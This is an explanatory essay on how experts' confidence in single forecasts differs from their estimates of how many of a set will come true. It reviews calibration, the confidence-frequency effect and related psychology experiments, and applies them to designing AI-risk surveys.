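# Confidence in single estimates and in sets of estimates: how to ask experts about AI risk

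## What does it mean to be confident in a set of estimates?

Researchers who study AI risk rely heavily on expert judgement because many of the events that worry them have never happened. They usually collect this judgement as probabilities. Suppose an expert makes ten forecasts about AI over the next five years (for example, that a certain law will pass or that some system will reach a certain score on a test) and gives each an 80% chance of coming true. A researcher then asks the expert how many of the ten will come true, and the expert answers six.

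The ten figures of 80% are item-level confidence, the probability a person gives that one answer or forecast is right. The answer "six" is set-level confidence, a person's judgement about a group of their own answers or forecasts taken together. Psychologists have compared the two since the 1980s, mostly with general-knowledge quizzes. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, gives a typical question: the subject decides whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, then marks a confidence between 50% and 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a blind guess between two cities is right half the time. After every fifty such questions, he and his co-workers asked subjects how many they thought they had got right. People's counts tend to be lower than their item-level confidences imply, a pattern that Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic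 Mental Models*, named the confidence-frequency effect.

### Calibration and overconfidence

Judging whether someone's confidence is well placed requires the outcomes of more than one estimate. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) gives the usual definition of calibration, which is that a person is calibrated if, of all the answers to which they assign a given probability, such as 75%, that percentage are correct. A forecaster who says 70% and turns out wrong has not necessarily made a mistake, but one who says 70% two hundred times and is right only half the time is poorly calibrated.

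Overconfidence is a cruder quantity, a single number for a whole set of answers:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of answers that are right

The difference is called overconfidence when it is positive and underconfidence when it is negative. If five of the expert's ten forecasts come true, the overconfidence is 80% − 50%, or 30 percentage points. Some psychologists have objected that the same data can seem to show overconfidence or underconfidence depending on whether the analyst plots accuracy against confidence or confidence against accuracy. Brenner and colleagues accept that the two plots differ, but point out that the difference between average confidence and average accuracy is the same in both, which is a good reason to use the simple formula.

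Overconfidence, measured as mean confidence minus the share of forecasts that come true, can hide large errors. For example, a forecaster might give 60% to five forecasts and 100% to another five, and see four of each five come true. Mean confidence and the share that came true are both 80%, so overconfidence is zero. But the forecaster was underconfident by 20 percentage points on the first five and overconfident by 20 on the second, and these errors cancel in the average. The forecasts give the right total to someone who only needs to know how many of the ten will come true, but they could mislead someone who relies on a single forecast given 100%.

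### How many forecasts should come true

Ten forecasts at 80% each imply an expected total of eight, and the proof is short. Give each forecast a variable *X* that equals 1 if the forecast comes true and 0 if it does not. If the probability of its coming true is *p*, the expected value of *X* is 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*), which is just *p*. The number of forecasts that come true is the sum of these variables, and expected values add:

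expected number true = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Adding up the probabilities gives the number of forecasts a person should expect to come true, even when the probabilities differ. Someone who makes three forecasts at 95%, 60% and 10% should expect 1.65 of them to come true. Dividing the sum by the number of forecasts gives the person's mean confidence, which is therefore the share of forecasts they should expect to come true. This is why mean confidence appears in the formula for overconfidence.

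Lecture slides from the University of Washington note that linearity of expectation does not require the variables to be independent. LibreTexts' *Linearity of Expectation* gives the example of two dice, whose expected sum is 7 even if someone controls them to act together, as long as each die on its own remains fair. This matters for AI forecasts because many of them will fail together if technical progress stalls.

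Links between events change how much the number of forecasts that come true varies, but not its average. If the ten forecasts are independent, the number that come true will usually be near eight, with about a 12% chance of six or fewer. If all ten depend on one underlying fact, so that either every forecast comes true or none does, there is an 80% chance of ten and a 20% chance of zero. The total can then never be eight, but its expected value is still 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

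An expert who gives each of ten predictions an 80% probability but expects six to come true has contradicted themselves. They could fix this by raising the expected count to eight, lowering the probabilities until they average 60%, or adjusting both until they agree.

The experts' answers may still be consistent, because "How many will come true?" can sound like a request for the single most likely number. When events are linked, that number can differ noticeably from the average. For example, an expert might think there is a 40% chance that exactly six will come true, a 10% chance of eight, a 20% chance of nine and a 30% chance of ten. The average is then eight but the most likely total is six, so the expert can give both answers without contradiction. Probably few people have such a distribution in mind, but a researcher who wants to test for a contradiction still has to make clear that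 the question is about the average.

The contradiction also does not show which of the two answers is wrong. If *c* is mean item-level confidence, *g* is the share of forecasts the expert guesses will come true, and *s* is the share that does, then the item-level error is *c* − *s* and the set-level error is *g* − *s*. The difference between these errors is *c* − *g*, which in the example is 80% − 60% = 20 points. Because this difference does not depend on *s*, a researcher can find the disagreement at the interview, years before all the outcomes are known, which is useful for a subject like AI risk. For the same reason, the difference cannot show which answer is closer to the outcomes. If eight forecasts come true, the individual probabilities were about right on average and the count was too low. If six do, the count was right. If four do, both were too high. Even then, a single set of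 ten would be weak evidence, because a perfectly calibrated expert with ten independent forecasts at 80% would see six or fewer come true about one time in eight.

### Three meanings of "aggregate"

Part of the confusion in this area is a matter of vocabulary. People use "aggregate" for at least three different numbers:

- A judgement over one expert's many answers, as in "about six of my ten forecasts will come true". This is set-level confidence.
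- The probability of a compound outcome, meaning an event that consists of several others, such as all ten forecasts coming true. For the expert in the example this is about 11% if the forecasts are independent and could be as high as 80% if they stand or fall together.
- A number that an analyst computes from many experts' answers to the same question, or pooled estimate. If one expert gives a forecast 80% and another gives it 40%, their average is 60%.

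The figure of 60% has now appeared twice. The first time, it was one expert's opinion of their own forecasts, given as "six out of ten". The second time, it was the average of two experts' estimates, 80% and 40%, and quite possibly an opinion that neither expert holds. A reader who sees "60% in aggregate" in a summary can't tell which is meant. The difference matters because an expert's own count may not fit their individual answers, while an average may hide the reason the two experts disagree.

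All three meanings come up in AI risk surveys. Each respondent answers many questions, so one question is how good that person's answers are as a group. Many people answer each question, and readers want one number, so someone has to pool the answers. The outcomes of most concern, such as a catastrophe caused by AI, also tend to be compound, in that either several things have to go wrong together or any one of several disasters would be enough.

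Psychologists also use "aggregate" in a sense that differs from set-level confidence. In Brenner and colleagues' "aggregate condition", subjects estimated what percentage of the people with a given personality profile had chosen a particular answer to a question about themselves. Each estimate concerned other people's behaviour on a single question, not how many of the subject's own answers were right.

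### The dispute over single events and frequencies

All of this assumes that 80% confidence in one forecast and eight out of ten forecasts being correct are the same kind of quantity. Gigerenzer disputed that assumption in a 1991 chapter. He argued that people don't violate probability theory when their confidence in single answers differs from the share they get right in the long run, and he drew support from two schools of thought that otherwise largely disagree.

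For frequentists, probability is the relative frequency of an event in a long series of repetitions. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the term "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to a single event. His example of a question outside the theory was the probability that Germany would at some time go to war with Liberia. An AI forecast is much more like the Liberia question than a coin toss. For subjectivists such as the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, a probability is a person's degree of belief and can apply to a single event, but the test of rationality is whether the person's beliefs are consistent with each other. De Finetti held that no experience can prove an individual's probability right or wrong. By either standard, someone who is 80% confident on average and right 60% of the time has not violated the laws of probability. Gigerenzer concluded that comparing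 the two figures means comparing different kinds of things.

Brenner and colleagues replied without taking a side on what probability is. Experimenters in calibration studies tell their subjects to use the scale so that, for example, 70% of the statements they rate at 70% are true. In several experiments they also paid subjects by that criterion. A subject whose 70% answers are right half the time has at least not used the scale as instructed. People also use this scale to inform one another outside the laboratory. If a lawyer tells a client that the chance of winning is 99%, the client may be justifiably upset to learn that the lawyer wins only 75% of the cases he rates at 99%.

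The philosopher Vranas (2000), in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, went further and argued that Gigerenzer had misdescribed the comparison. Researchers take a level of confidence that a person has used many times and check how often the person was right when using it. They do not compare confidence in a single event with a long-run frequency. Vranas quotes an older review, which says that one false statement rated at 0.7 shows nothing, but if someone gives 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, something is wrong with the assessments. This seems correct, and it refutes Gigerenzer's original charge that researchers were comparing two different kinds of thing. It does not quite show that everyone ought to be well calibrated. Vranas argues for that using examples with surgeons and weather forecasters, and he concedes that a general-knowledge quiz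 is different. He also reports Gigerenzer's response that a few reasonable examples cannot justify a general norm.

Whatever one makes of that exchange, an expert who gives each of ten forecasts an 80% probability but expects six to come true has inconsistent beliefs. This is a conflict between two of the expert's own beliefs, unlike overconfidence, which is a mismatch between beliefs and the world, and de Finetti required a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other. Nor is the expected count a frequency in von Mises's sense, since it concerns ten particular forecasts and not a long series. Taroni, Garbolino and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciliation of subjective probabilities and frequencies in forensic science*, quote de Finetti as saying that probabilities and expectations are both subjective and concern a single event or a single unknown quantity, while observed frequencies are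 objective data. The expected number of true forecasts is therefore subjective, like the ten probabilities. A strict frequentist can still refuse to call the 80% figures probabilities, but then it is hard to see what a survey that collects such figures could be measuring. Gigerenzer did not go that far. In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), he had no objection to people applying the laws of probability to single events, and objected only to imposing the practice on experimental subjects as a norm of sound reasoning.

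Taroni and colleagues also describe how a subjectivist can learn from a track record. A person regards a series of trials as exchangeable if they think the order of the results doesn't affect the probability of the sequence. If they do, updating by Bayes' theorem moves their probabilities towards the observed frequency as results accumulate. An expert who finds that their past 80% forecasts came true 60% of the time therefore has reason to lower the next one, provided they see it as the same kind of forecast as the earlier ones. That condition is hard to meet for AI forecasts, which range from test scores to the passage of laws to human extinction.

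A later version of Gigerenzer's objection has more force for surveys. Replying to Vranas, Gigerenzer (2001, *Content-blind norms, no norms, or good norms?*) described a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% probability of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five out of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. A probability for a single event doesn't specify the reference class, the group of cases the percentage refers to, so people supply one from their own point of view.

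The instruction that Brenner and colleagues cite closes the gap by specifying the class as all the statements to which the respondent gives 70%. This works only for respondents who have received the instruction. Designers of an AI survey who simply ask for "the probability" of a catastrophe cannot use this defence, and two experts who both write 10% may mean different things. The question "how many of these ten forecasts will come true?" specifies the class itself.

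## Do people judge a set of answers differently from single answers?

They do, and their estimate for the set is usually lower than their average confidence in the single answers. Brenner and colleagues credit the psychologist May with the first report of this difference, from a late-1980s study of what students knew about psychology. The students got 72% of the questions right. Their average confidence in each answer was 81%, but when May asked what share they had got right, their average estimate was 63%. The two judgements were 18 percentage points apart, with the students 9 points overconfident about single answers and 9 points too pessimistic about the set.

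On these figures, neither judgement was closer to the truth. Gigerenzer and colleagues, however, report that May's subjects' estimates of the share of their answers that were correct matched the true share better than their confidence ratings did. They may have meant another of her data sets.

### Quiz questions and random questions

Gigerenzer and colleagues ran the most informative experiments on the subject, because they controlled where the questions came from. Quiz writers tend to choose hard or misleading questions. For example, a quiz is likely to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone gets it wrong (the answer is Rome), but unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. Someone whose sense of geography works well in ordinary life could therefore look overconfident on such a quiz.

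To test this, they gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. One set had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether the zipper dates from before or after 1920. For the other, they drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked which city was larger in each possible pair. This made 300 questions, none of them picked for being difficult. The students received no feedback. They rated their confidence after each of the 350 answers, and after every 50 they estimated how many of those 50 they had got right.

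On the general-knowledge questions, the students got 52.9% right with a mean confidence of 66.7%, so they were overconfident by 13.8 percentage points. Only 72.4% of the answers they rated at 100% were right. Their estimates of how many answers they got right were much more accurate, falling short of the true score by an average of only about one answer in 50. That average is small partly because low and high guesses cancelled out, with 44 students guessing too low, 35 too high and only one exactly right.

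On the city pairs, the students' confidence ratings were accurate, averaging 70.8% when 71.7% of their answers were right. But they underestimated their scores by about nine answers in every 50. One student got 40, 38, 40, 36, 35 and 32 right in the six blocks of 50 and guessed 28, 30, 23, 25, 23 and 23. Three of those guesses are below 25, the expected score from tossing a coin for every answer. Of the 80 students, 71 guessed too low and 8 too high, and the average error was about as large in the last block as in the first.

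As percentages, the students' estimated counts of correct answers were about 51% for the general-knowledge questions and 53% for the city questions, while their actual scores were 53% and 72%. Their estimates barely rose even though they did much better on the city questions. They guessed about half both times, which happened to be right for the general-knowledge set, so that result doesn't show that people know their own totals. Their confidence ratings also rose only slightly, from 67% to 71%, which happened to be close to their actual score on the city questions.

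Gigerenzer and colleagues also checked whether the subject matter was responsible. They picked out 50 city questions as difficult as the 50 general-knowledge questions, and the students were overconfident on those too. Gigerenzer and colleagues take this as evidence that selecting questions causes overconfidence, but it fits equally well with Brenner and colleagues' view that difficulty matters more than selection.

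Neither a warning nor a prize reduced the students' overconfidence. Half of the students read beforehand that people in earlier studies had overestimated their knowledge, and their ratings were indistinguishable from everyone else's. Half could win 20 marks or a bottle of French champagne for the best performance in their group. The prize made overconfidence slightly worse, mainly among students who had not read the warning, perhaps because they thought the prize was for the most correct answers. With or without the warning and the prize, the students underestimated their scores on the city questions by eight to ten answers in 50.

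### Two set-level answers from the same students

At the end of the session, the students received a copy of the confidence scale and estimated what percentage of their answers at each level were right. These estimates were also about sets of answers, but the answers were grouped by confidence rather than by when they came up. Taken literally, the students' ratings of 81–90% implied that about 85% of those answers were right. The students estimated 73%, and the true figure was 75%. For answers rated 61–70%, they estimated that 57% were right, and 66% were. For answers rated 100%, they estimated 93%, and 89% were right.

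Over all 350 questions, the students' confidence in single answers averaged about 70%, their estimates by confidence level averaged 65% and their counts after each block averaged about 53%. The true share of correct answers was 69%. The estimates and the counts were both judgements about sets of the same answers, but they differed by about 12 points. The estimates, which the students made with the scale in front of them, were much closer to the truth.

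If an AI expert gives a low count for a whole set of forecasts, it doesn't necessarily reflect what the expert believes about the set, because a different question about the same set might have produced a higher figure. The experiment can't show exactly why the two figures differed, since the estimates by confidence level also came last, after the students had seen all the questions.

### A wider scale, a clearer instruction and shorter sets

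Gigerenzer and colleagues tested whether the gap came from the response scales. Confidence ratings could not go below 50%, while counts could be anything from 0 to 50, so only the counts could be very low. The researchers repeated the experiment with 97 new students and let 47 of them rate their confidence from 0% to 100%. Only 1.1% of these students' ratings were below 50%, and about half of those came from one person. On the general-knowledge questions, overconfidence was 14.4 points with the 0–100% scale and 16.4 with the 50–100% scale. On the city questions, it was 3.7 and 1.8, respectively. The counts were essentially the same in both groups.

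The experimenters also told all 97 students, in writing and out loud, that X% of the answers they rated at X% should be right. Brenner and colleagues rely on this kind of instruction when they defend calibration studies, but it did not close the gap between the two judgements. Among the students who counted after every 50 questions, the gap was 19 points on the general-knowledge questions and 16 on the cities.

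After the experiment, 67 of the students estimated that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were wrong. The experimenters pointed out that this meant they had not followed the instruction. Most replied that they had been certain of each single answer, but knew that some would be wrong and couldn't tell which ones to correct. Their judgements were still inconsistent, although the reply is understandable. A student who expected one in twenty of their "certain" answers to be wrong could have used the scale's 95% mark for all twenty, without knowing which one was wrong.

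The second experiment also varied the size of the set. Some students counted after every 50 questions, and others after every 10, 5 or 2. The gap shrank a great deal as the sets got shorter:

| | Gap with sets of 50 | Gap with sets of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions | 18.9 points | 6.9 points |
| City questions | 15.7 points | 3.3 points |

Neither the confidence ratings nor the scores differed reliably between the groups, so the gap shrank because the students who judged shorter sets gave higher counts. Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people can still remember their ratings after two questions and use them. However, someone who rates two answers at 75% each should expect 1.5 to be right, and if they answer in whole numbers they have to say one or two. Rounding could push the average for sets of two either way, so the remaining gaps of 7 and 3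 points may not mean much.

Treadwell and Nelson (1996), in *Availability of Information and the Aggregation of Confidence in Prior Decisions*, also tried smaller sets and found that the gap, which they call the aggregation effect, remained. It also remained when people rated their single answers after a delay, and when the experimenters used different kinds of item lists and reminders. This is compatible with the Konstanz result, where the gap shrank a lot but did not vanish. An AI survey that asks about five forecasts at a time will probably get counts that fit the individual probabilities better than one that asks about fifty, but there is no reason to expect the two to match.

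### Does the gap appear in other studies and other tasks?

Brenner and colleagues list several later studies that repeated May's pattern, and add that the size of the underestimate varied considerably. One of these, *The effect of choosing on confidence in choice* (Sniezek, Paese and Switzer, 1990), also compared ways of rating confidence in single answers. Chow (1999), in *The Effects of Choice and Ego-Involvement on Confidence Judgments*, reports that the experimenters divided 104 undergraduates into three groups. One group chose between two answers to each general-knowledge question and then rated the probability that they had chosen correctly. Another rated the probability that an answer circled in advance was right. The last group rated their chance of getting each question right, without giving an answer.

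The people who chose for themselves were the least overconfident of the three groups, and they also got a higher share of the questions right. The people who rated circled answers were the most overconfident. Sniezek and colleagues had expected the people who chose for themselves to be the most overconfident, because they would feel committed to their choice and look for reasons to support it. Asking for the probability of being wrong instead of the probability of being right made no difference.

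According to Chow, Ronis and Yates found much the same thing in 1987, using quiz questions and predictions of professional basketball games. Overconfidence was 9.8 points among people who chose an answer and then rated it on a scale from 0% to 100%, and 16.5 points among people who rated a circled answer on the same scale. Chow's own experiment pointed the same way, but one by Scherer and De La Castro in 1998 found the opposite, so the direction of the effect isn't settled. Still, the experiments make it hard to treat confidence in single items as a fixed quantity to compare with the count, because the size of the gap depends partly on how the experimenter asks about those items. AI surveys usually present a statement about the future and ask how probable it is, which is closer to rating a circled answer than to choosing one.

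*The confidence-frequency effect* (Fleisig and Zakay, 2014) reports complete figures for a more recent quiz experiment. The researchers gave 40 students 40 two-choice questions on subjects from the Israeli school curriculum, leaving out any that the researchers thought misleading. The students got 70.9% right. Their mean confidence was 76.9%, but on average they thought they had got only 57.3% right, a gap of almost 20 points even without trick questions. Their estimates of how many they got right also varied much more from student to student than their average confidence ratings did. The standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) was about 20 points for the estimates and 7 for the ratings.

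All of these quizzes asked people about answers they had already given, whereas an AI forecaster has to look ahead. Stone, Rittmayer and colleagues (2011), in *Demonstrating and eliminating the aggregation effect in physical skill tasks*, came closer to forecasting by asking people to predict their own success at throwing. In three experiments, people tossed rings, ping-pong balls or basketballs, and gave their confidence both in individual tosses and in the number they would make. They were again more confident about the individual tosses than about the total. This is good evidence that the gap does not depend on being able to get half the answers right by guessing, as people can in a two-choice quiz.

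Stone and colleagues also eliminated the gap in two of their experiments by manipulating the base rate (how often tosses succeed in general) that went with the individual case. They conclude that people normally judge a single toss by its features, and a series by their general ability at the game. Whatever the explanation, the gap evidently depends on what people have in mind when they answer, and an experimenter can change that. But people are much more familiar with their skill at basketball than with their skill at forecasting AI, and AI experts may have no comparable sense of how often they succeed.

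Experiments on vision have studied confidence in sets of judgements without asking for any numbers. Twenty observers looked at two series of striped patches and judged whether each patch was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a reference angle. Both series had the same number of patches (one, two, four or eight), but the patches in one were easier to judge. The observers then chose the series in which they were more confident of having judged correctly. They picked the easier series more often than chance, and 19 of the 20 were better at this when the series were longer. They must therefore have been combining information from several judgements, not just remembering one.

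A simple average of the observers' confidence over the series predicted their choices better than their highest or lowest confidence in it. The observers also seem to have given extra weight to how quickly they had responded to the most recent patches. In a similar experiment, 50 observers chose between the two series before judging any of the patches. The benefit of a longer series was smaller in this experiment, and 32 of the 50 observers showed it.

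These observers never estimated a total, so the experiments can't show whether set-level confidence was too high or too low. They do show that people can, to some extent, combine their confidence in single judgements to compare two short series. Estimating a total accurately is a different skill, since someone might know that they did better on one set than on another and still underestimate their score on both. Treadwell and Nelson found that people's single-item judgements discriminated better than their aggregate ones, meaning roughly that high confidence in one answer was a better sign of success than high confidence in a set. An expert's individual probabilities may therefore be a better guide than their count to where they are likely to be right.

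### Which judgement is closer to the truth?

The table compares the ratings, counts and scores for the quizzes with complete figures. The rows for the second Konstanz experiment include only the students who counted after every 50 questions. All figures are percentages, except the gap, which is in percentage points.

| Experiment | Mean item-level confidence | Own estimate of share right | Gap | Share actually right |
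|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, psychology questions | 81 | 63 | 18 | 72 |
| Gigerenzer and colleagues, first experiment, general knowledge | 67 | 51 | 16 | 53 |
| First experiment, random city pairs | 71 | 53 | 18 | 72 |
| Second experiment, general knowledge | 71 | 52 | 19 | 57 |
| Second experiment, random city pairs | 79 | 64 | 16 | 75 |
| Fleisig and Zakay, school subjects | 77 | 57 | 20 | 71 |

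The gap is between 16 and 20 points in every row. Fleisig and Zakay also cite a figure of about 15 from Hoffrage, one of Gigerenzer's co-workers. Everyone in the table was a student answering two-choice questions, and four of the six rows come from one laboratory, so the gap may vary more in other tasks. The direction of the gap has broader support, because the throwing experiments found it too.

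The accuracy of the two judgements is much less steady. The count was closer to the truth in both rows where students got only a little over half of the questions right. The ratings were closer in three of the four rows where students got more than 70% right, and in May's study the two were equally far off. This pattern would be expected if both judgements change little with the difficulty of the questions. The ratings would then stay around 65–80% and the counts around 50–65%, and each would look accurate when the true score fell within its range.

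If the two judgements are 18 points apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 9 points or more, whatever the score turns out to be. A researcher can't use the pattern in the table to decide in advance which of an AI expert's two answers to trust, because the pattern depends on the share of forecasts that come true.

The gap between ratings and counts also varies a good deal from person to person. In the second Konstanz experiment, 82 of the 97 students had a higher average rating than average count on the general-knowledge questions, and 83 did on the city questions. About one student in seven showed no gap or the opposite gap. A researcher who has only an expert's individual probabilities could subtract 18 points to estimate the expert's set-level confidence, but this would make the estimate worse for some experts. The wide spread of counts in Fleisig and Zakay's experiment is another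 reason to ask each expert directly.

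## Why do the two judgements differ, and which is more accurate?

Most explanations of the gap start from the idea that people think about different things when they make the two judgements. They think about the cities when rating their confidence in an answer about two cities, but when estimating their score, they think about how they usually do on quizzes or how many answers they felt sure of. Psychologists disagree about which of these matters, and so about what would close the gap. The evidence supports the general idea better than any detailed version of it, and gives no reason to think that either judgement is generally more accurate.

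### Cues about cities and cues about tests

The most detailed explanation is the theory of probabilistic mental models, which Gigerenzer and colleagues developed alongside their experiments in Konstanz. Suppose someone has to say whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. If they remember both populations, they can answer with complete confidence. Otherwise they look for a cue, meaning some fact about the cities that tends to go with size. One cue is whether a city has a team in the Bundesliga, the top German football league. The validity of this cue is a conditional probability:

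validity = P(city A is larger, given that A has a team and B does not)

For West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, it was 91% in the 1988/89 season.

According to the theory, people try their cues in order of validity and stop at the first one that separates the two cities. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a football team, so the person tries other cues until one does, such as the fact that Bonn was then the capital. They choose the city that the cue favours and give the cue's validity as their confidence. Someone who picks a city because of its football team should therefore say about 91%, and someone who finds no usable cue should guess and say 50%.

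The theory also assumes that people have learned these validities accurately from experience. If so, their ratings will be right on average for pairs of cities drawn at random. But the ratings will be too high if a quiz writer has picked pairs for which the usual cues point to the wrong city.

When people are asked how many of their last 50 answers were right, they think about tests in general and use different cues than they use for a single answer, such as their scores on earlier tests. Because tests usually contain some tricky questions, they expect a modest score. Gigerenzer and colleagues compare this to a wine taster whose friend sometimes serves an untypical bottle. The taster can be fairly sure of each guess and still expect to be wrong quite often in the long run. If the friend began choosing bottles at random without telling him, the taster would do better than he expected. The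 comparison helps explain the gap, but the taster is still inconsistent, because if he knows about the odd bottles, he should be less sure of each wine.

Some of the Konstanz results fit this account well. In the first experiment, the students' counts were nearly the same for both sets of questions, as one would expect if they were thinking about quizzes in general. When the researchers asked students in the second experiment how they arrived at their ratings, most mentioned cues, such as a city being in the Ruhr, where most cities are rather large. There was no sign in the interviews that the students had also considered how well they expected to do overall.

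Other results fit the theory less well. In the second experiment, the students who estimated their number of correct answers after every 50 questions put their score 12 points higher on the cities than on general knowledge, so they must have used something besides a general impression of quizzes. The theory also implies that the estimates students gave for each confidence level at the end of the session should have been about as low as those made after every 50 questions. They were about 12 points higher, and Gigerenzer and colleagues acknowledge that the underestimate was smaller than expected. They also say in a footnote that they developed parts of the theory after the first experiment, although they tested those parts in the second.

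### Sources, strength and scales

Sniezek and colleagues, and later Schneider (1995), proposed a looser version of the same idea, the dual-source hypothesis that ratings and counts draw on different information. Fleisig and Zakay call it vague and too general. This seems fair, since on its own it does not predict which judgement will be lower.

In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (2012, first published in 1992) distinguish the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how clearly the evidence points one way, such as how warm a letter of recommendation is. Weight is how trustworthy the evidence is, such as how credible the letter's writer is. They argue that people attend to strength and neglect weight.

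A coin shows the difference exactly. Suppose it has a 60:40 bias, and a bias towards heads and a bias towards tails are equally likely at the start. Each head multiplies the odds of a heads bias by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by the same amount:

odds of a heads bias = 1.5^(heads − tails)

Three heads in three tosses and ten heads in seventeen both put heads ahead by three. The odds are therefore about 3.4 to 1 in both cases, a probability of 77%. But three out of three looks more impressive than ten out of seventeen, so someone who neglects weight will be more confident after the three tosses.

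In Griffin and Tversky's account, people rate a single answer mainly by comparing the arguments for and against it, which is a matter of strength. When they estimate how many of their answers are right, they consider how hard the task is, how much they know and how they have done on similar problems, which have more to do with weight. A sports commentator might judge a single game by comparing the two teams, but estimate how many games he will call correctly from how predictable the sport is. If this is right, the gap between the two judgements should be largest for people who have strong arguments about things that are hard to predict. An AI expert with a detailed case for each of ten forecasts about the next decade could easily be in that position.

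Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, describe a similar contrast between an inside view and an outside view. Someone taking the inside view predicts a case from its details and a story about how it will unfold. Someone taking the outside view treats it as one of many similar cases and asks how those usually turn out. Kahneman and Tversky think people favour the inside view even when they know the relevant statistics. For example, students and professors know that they tend to be too optimistic about academic projects, but still underestimate how long the next one will take.

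Regression to the mean would explain the gap even if people think about the same things when making both judgements. Judgements with a lot of random error tend to fall near the middle of the scale. The middle is 50% for a count but 75% for a rating between 50% and 100%, so the same uncertain impression could produce a lower count than rating. This explanation requires the scales to have different middles, because random errors alone would cancel out in the averages. The second Konstanz experiment counts against it. Letting students rate from 0% to 100% gave both scales the same middle, but their overconfidence and their counts stayed much the same.

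Some researchers have used random error to explain overconfidence itself. Harvey (1997) objected that they seemed to be using "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon from the one psychologists had set out to explain. He also concluded that no single theory could account for everything that influences confidence.

### Counting only the sure answers

A simpler possibility is that people forget that guesses are often right. Fleisig and Zakay describe an experiment by Liberman (2004) in which people answered two-choice questions, rated each answer and then estimated the percentage they had got right. One group also read that their estimate should be 50% or higher, because random answers would be right about half the time. People's overall estimates were lower than their average ratings without this reminder and higher with it. This is a large effect for a short instruction, but ruling out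 every estimate below 50% would have raised the average even if nobody had thought about the reason.

Griffin and Buehler (1999), in *Frequency, probability, and prediction*, asked people to explain in writing how they had estimated their score on 20 two-choice questions. According to Fleisig and Zakay, the explanations fell into three groups. People who counted only the answers they rated at 100% had the largest gap. Those who counted the answers they were fairly confident of and added some for guesses had a smaller gap. People who went by how hard the test felt, how much they thought they knew and how they had done on similar tests had the smallest gap.

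This result fits poorly with the theory of probabilistic mental models, under which the gap should have been largest for people who thought about tests in general and smallest for those who used their own ratings. But people chose their own method and explained it afterwards, so those who relied on past tests may have differed from the others in some other way.

Fleisig and Zakay developed these findings into the global-confidence heuristic, in which people count all the answers they were sure of, add about half of their guesses and ignore everything in between. Suppose someone rates three answers at 100%, three at 70% and four at 50%. They count the three sure answers and two of the guesses, making five, although their average rating of 71% implies about seven. The gap comes from ignoring the three answers rated at 70%, which should have added 2.1.

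To do this, people have to remember roughly how often they used each rating, and Fleisig and Zakay found that they could. Their 40 students tried to recall how many answers they had rated at each level. The recalled ratings averaged 75.7% when students filled in a blank table and 77.5% when they had a list of categories. The true average was 76.9%. With the list, the correlation between recalled and actual numbers was highest for ratings of 100% (0.76) and 50% (0.68). It was lowest for ratings in the 70s (0.14). This makes the heuristic plausible, since people best remember the ratings they would need for it, but it doesn't show that they use it.

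The Konstanz figures allow a rough check. In the first experiment, the students gave 27,999 ratings, of which 5,166 were 100% and 8,178 were 50%. Counting the sure answers and half of the guesses gives

(5,166 + 4,089) / 27,999 = 33%

which is far below their average count of about 53%. A looser rule works better. If students had counted every answer they rated above 80% and half of those they rated at 60% or less, they would have reached 55%. It is easy to find some rule that fits a single average, though, so this is weak support. If people do use the heuristic, they must count many answers as "sure" that they did not rate at 100%.

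### Smaller sets, delays and reminders

Treadwell and Nelson tested the theory of probabilistic mental models, regression to the mean and the dual-source hypothesis in two studies. If counts are low because people have forgotten their ratings, smaller sets and reminders should raise the counts. If ratings are high because the reasons for an answer are fresh in people's minds, a delay should lower the ratings. The gap remained despite these changes, which is a problem for any explanation based only on forgetting or timing.

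It is less of a problem for the theory of probabilistic mental models, because Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted that the gap would shrink in smaller sets, not disappear. The throwing experiments by Stone and colleagues are still the best evidence that the gap depends on what people have in mind.

### The same evidence for one person and for a group

In a quiz experiment, a rating is a probability and a count is a frequency, and people also base the two on different evidence. Either difference could cause the gap. Brenner and colleagues separated the two explanations by changing the form of the question while keeping the evidence the same.

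First, 206 Stanford students described themselves as introverted or extroverted, analytic or intuitive, and adaptive or decisive. They then answered 50 questions about their habits and preferences, such as whether they enjoyed gambling, and chose one occupation from each of 28 pairs. Another 39 students saw only a personality profile, such as "extrovert, intuitive, decisive". Some predicted the answers of one randomly chosen person with that profile and gave the probability that each prediction was right. The others predicted the answers most people with the profile had given and estimated the percentage who gave each one. Both groups used a scale from 50% to 100%.

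The two groups gave nearly the same answers. They differed significantly on 8 of the 78 questions for one profile and 10 for the other, and about 8 would be expected by chance. Confidence averaged 72.1% and accuracy 59.6%, so the students were overconfident by 12.5 points. The students who estimated percentages were no more accurate. For one profile, they estimated on average that 72% of people had given the answer in question, but the true figure was 56%. Their estimates were too high on 87% of the questions.

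If thinking in frequencies always made people more cautious, it should have made these students more cautious too. Brenner and colleagues conclude that the gap in quiz experiments comes from the evidence people use, not from the form of the question. This conclusion is reasonable, although 39 students is a small sample for showing that two groups are the same. The experimenters also didn't ask the students how many of their own predictions were right, and their estimates might well have been lower.

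The experiment also suggests why the students were overconfident. Their predictions closely followed other students' judgements of which answer was more typical of the profile, with correlations of 0.96 and 0.89. They would have done better to ignore the profile. A separate group guessed how common each answer was among students in general, and their guesses correlated more strongly with the real answers (0.61 and 0.75) than the predictions did (0.48 and 0.55). In a version of the experiment at Tel Aviv University, 86 people made predictions about an individual, with $20 prizes for the five most accurate. Their confidence averaged 76.9% and their accuracy 56.7%.

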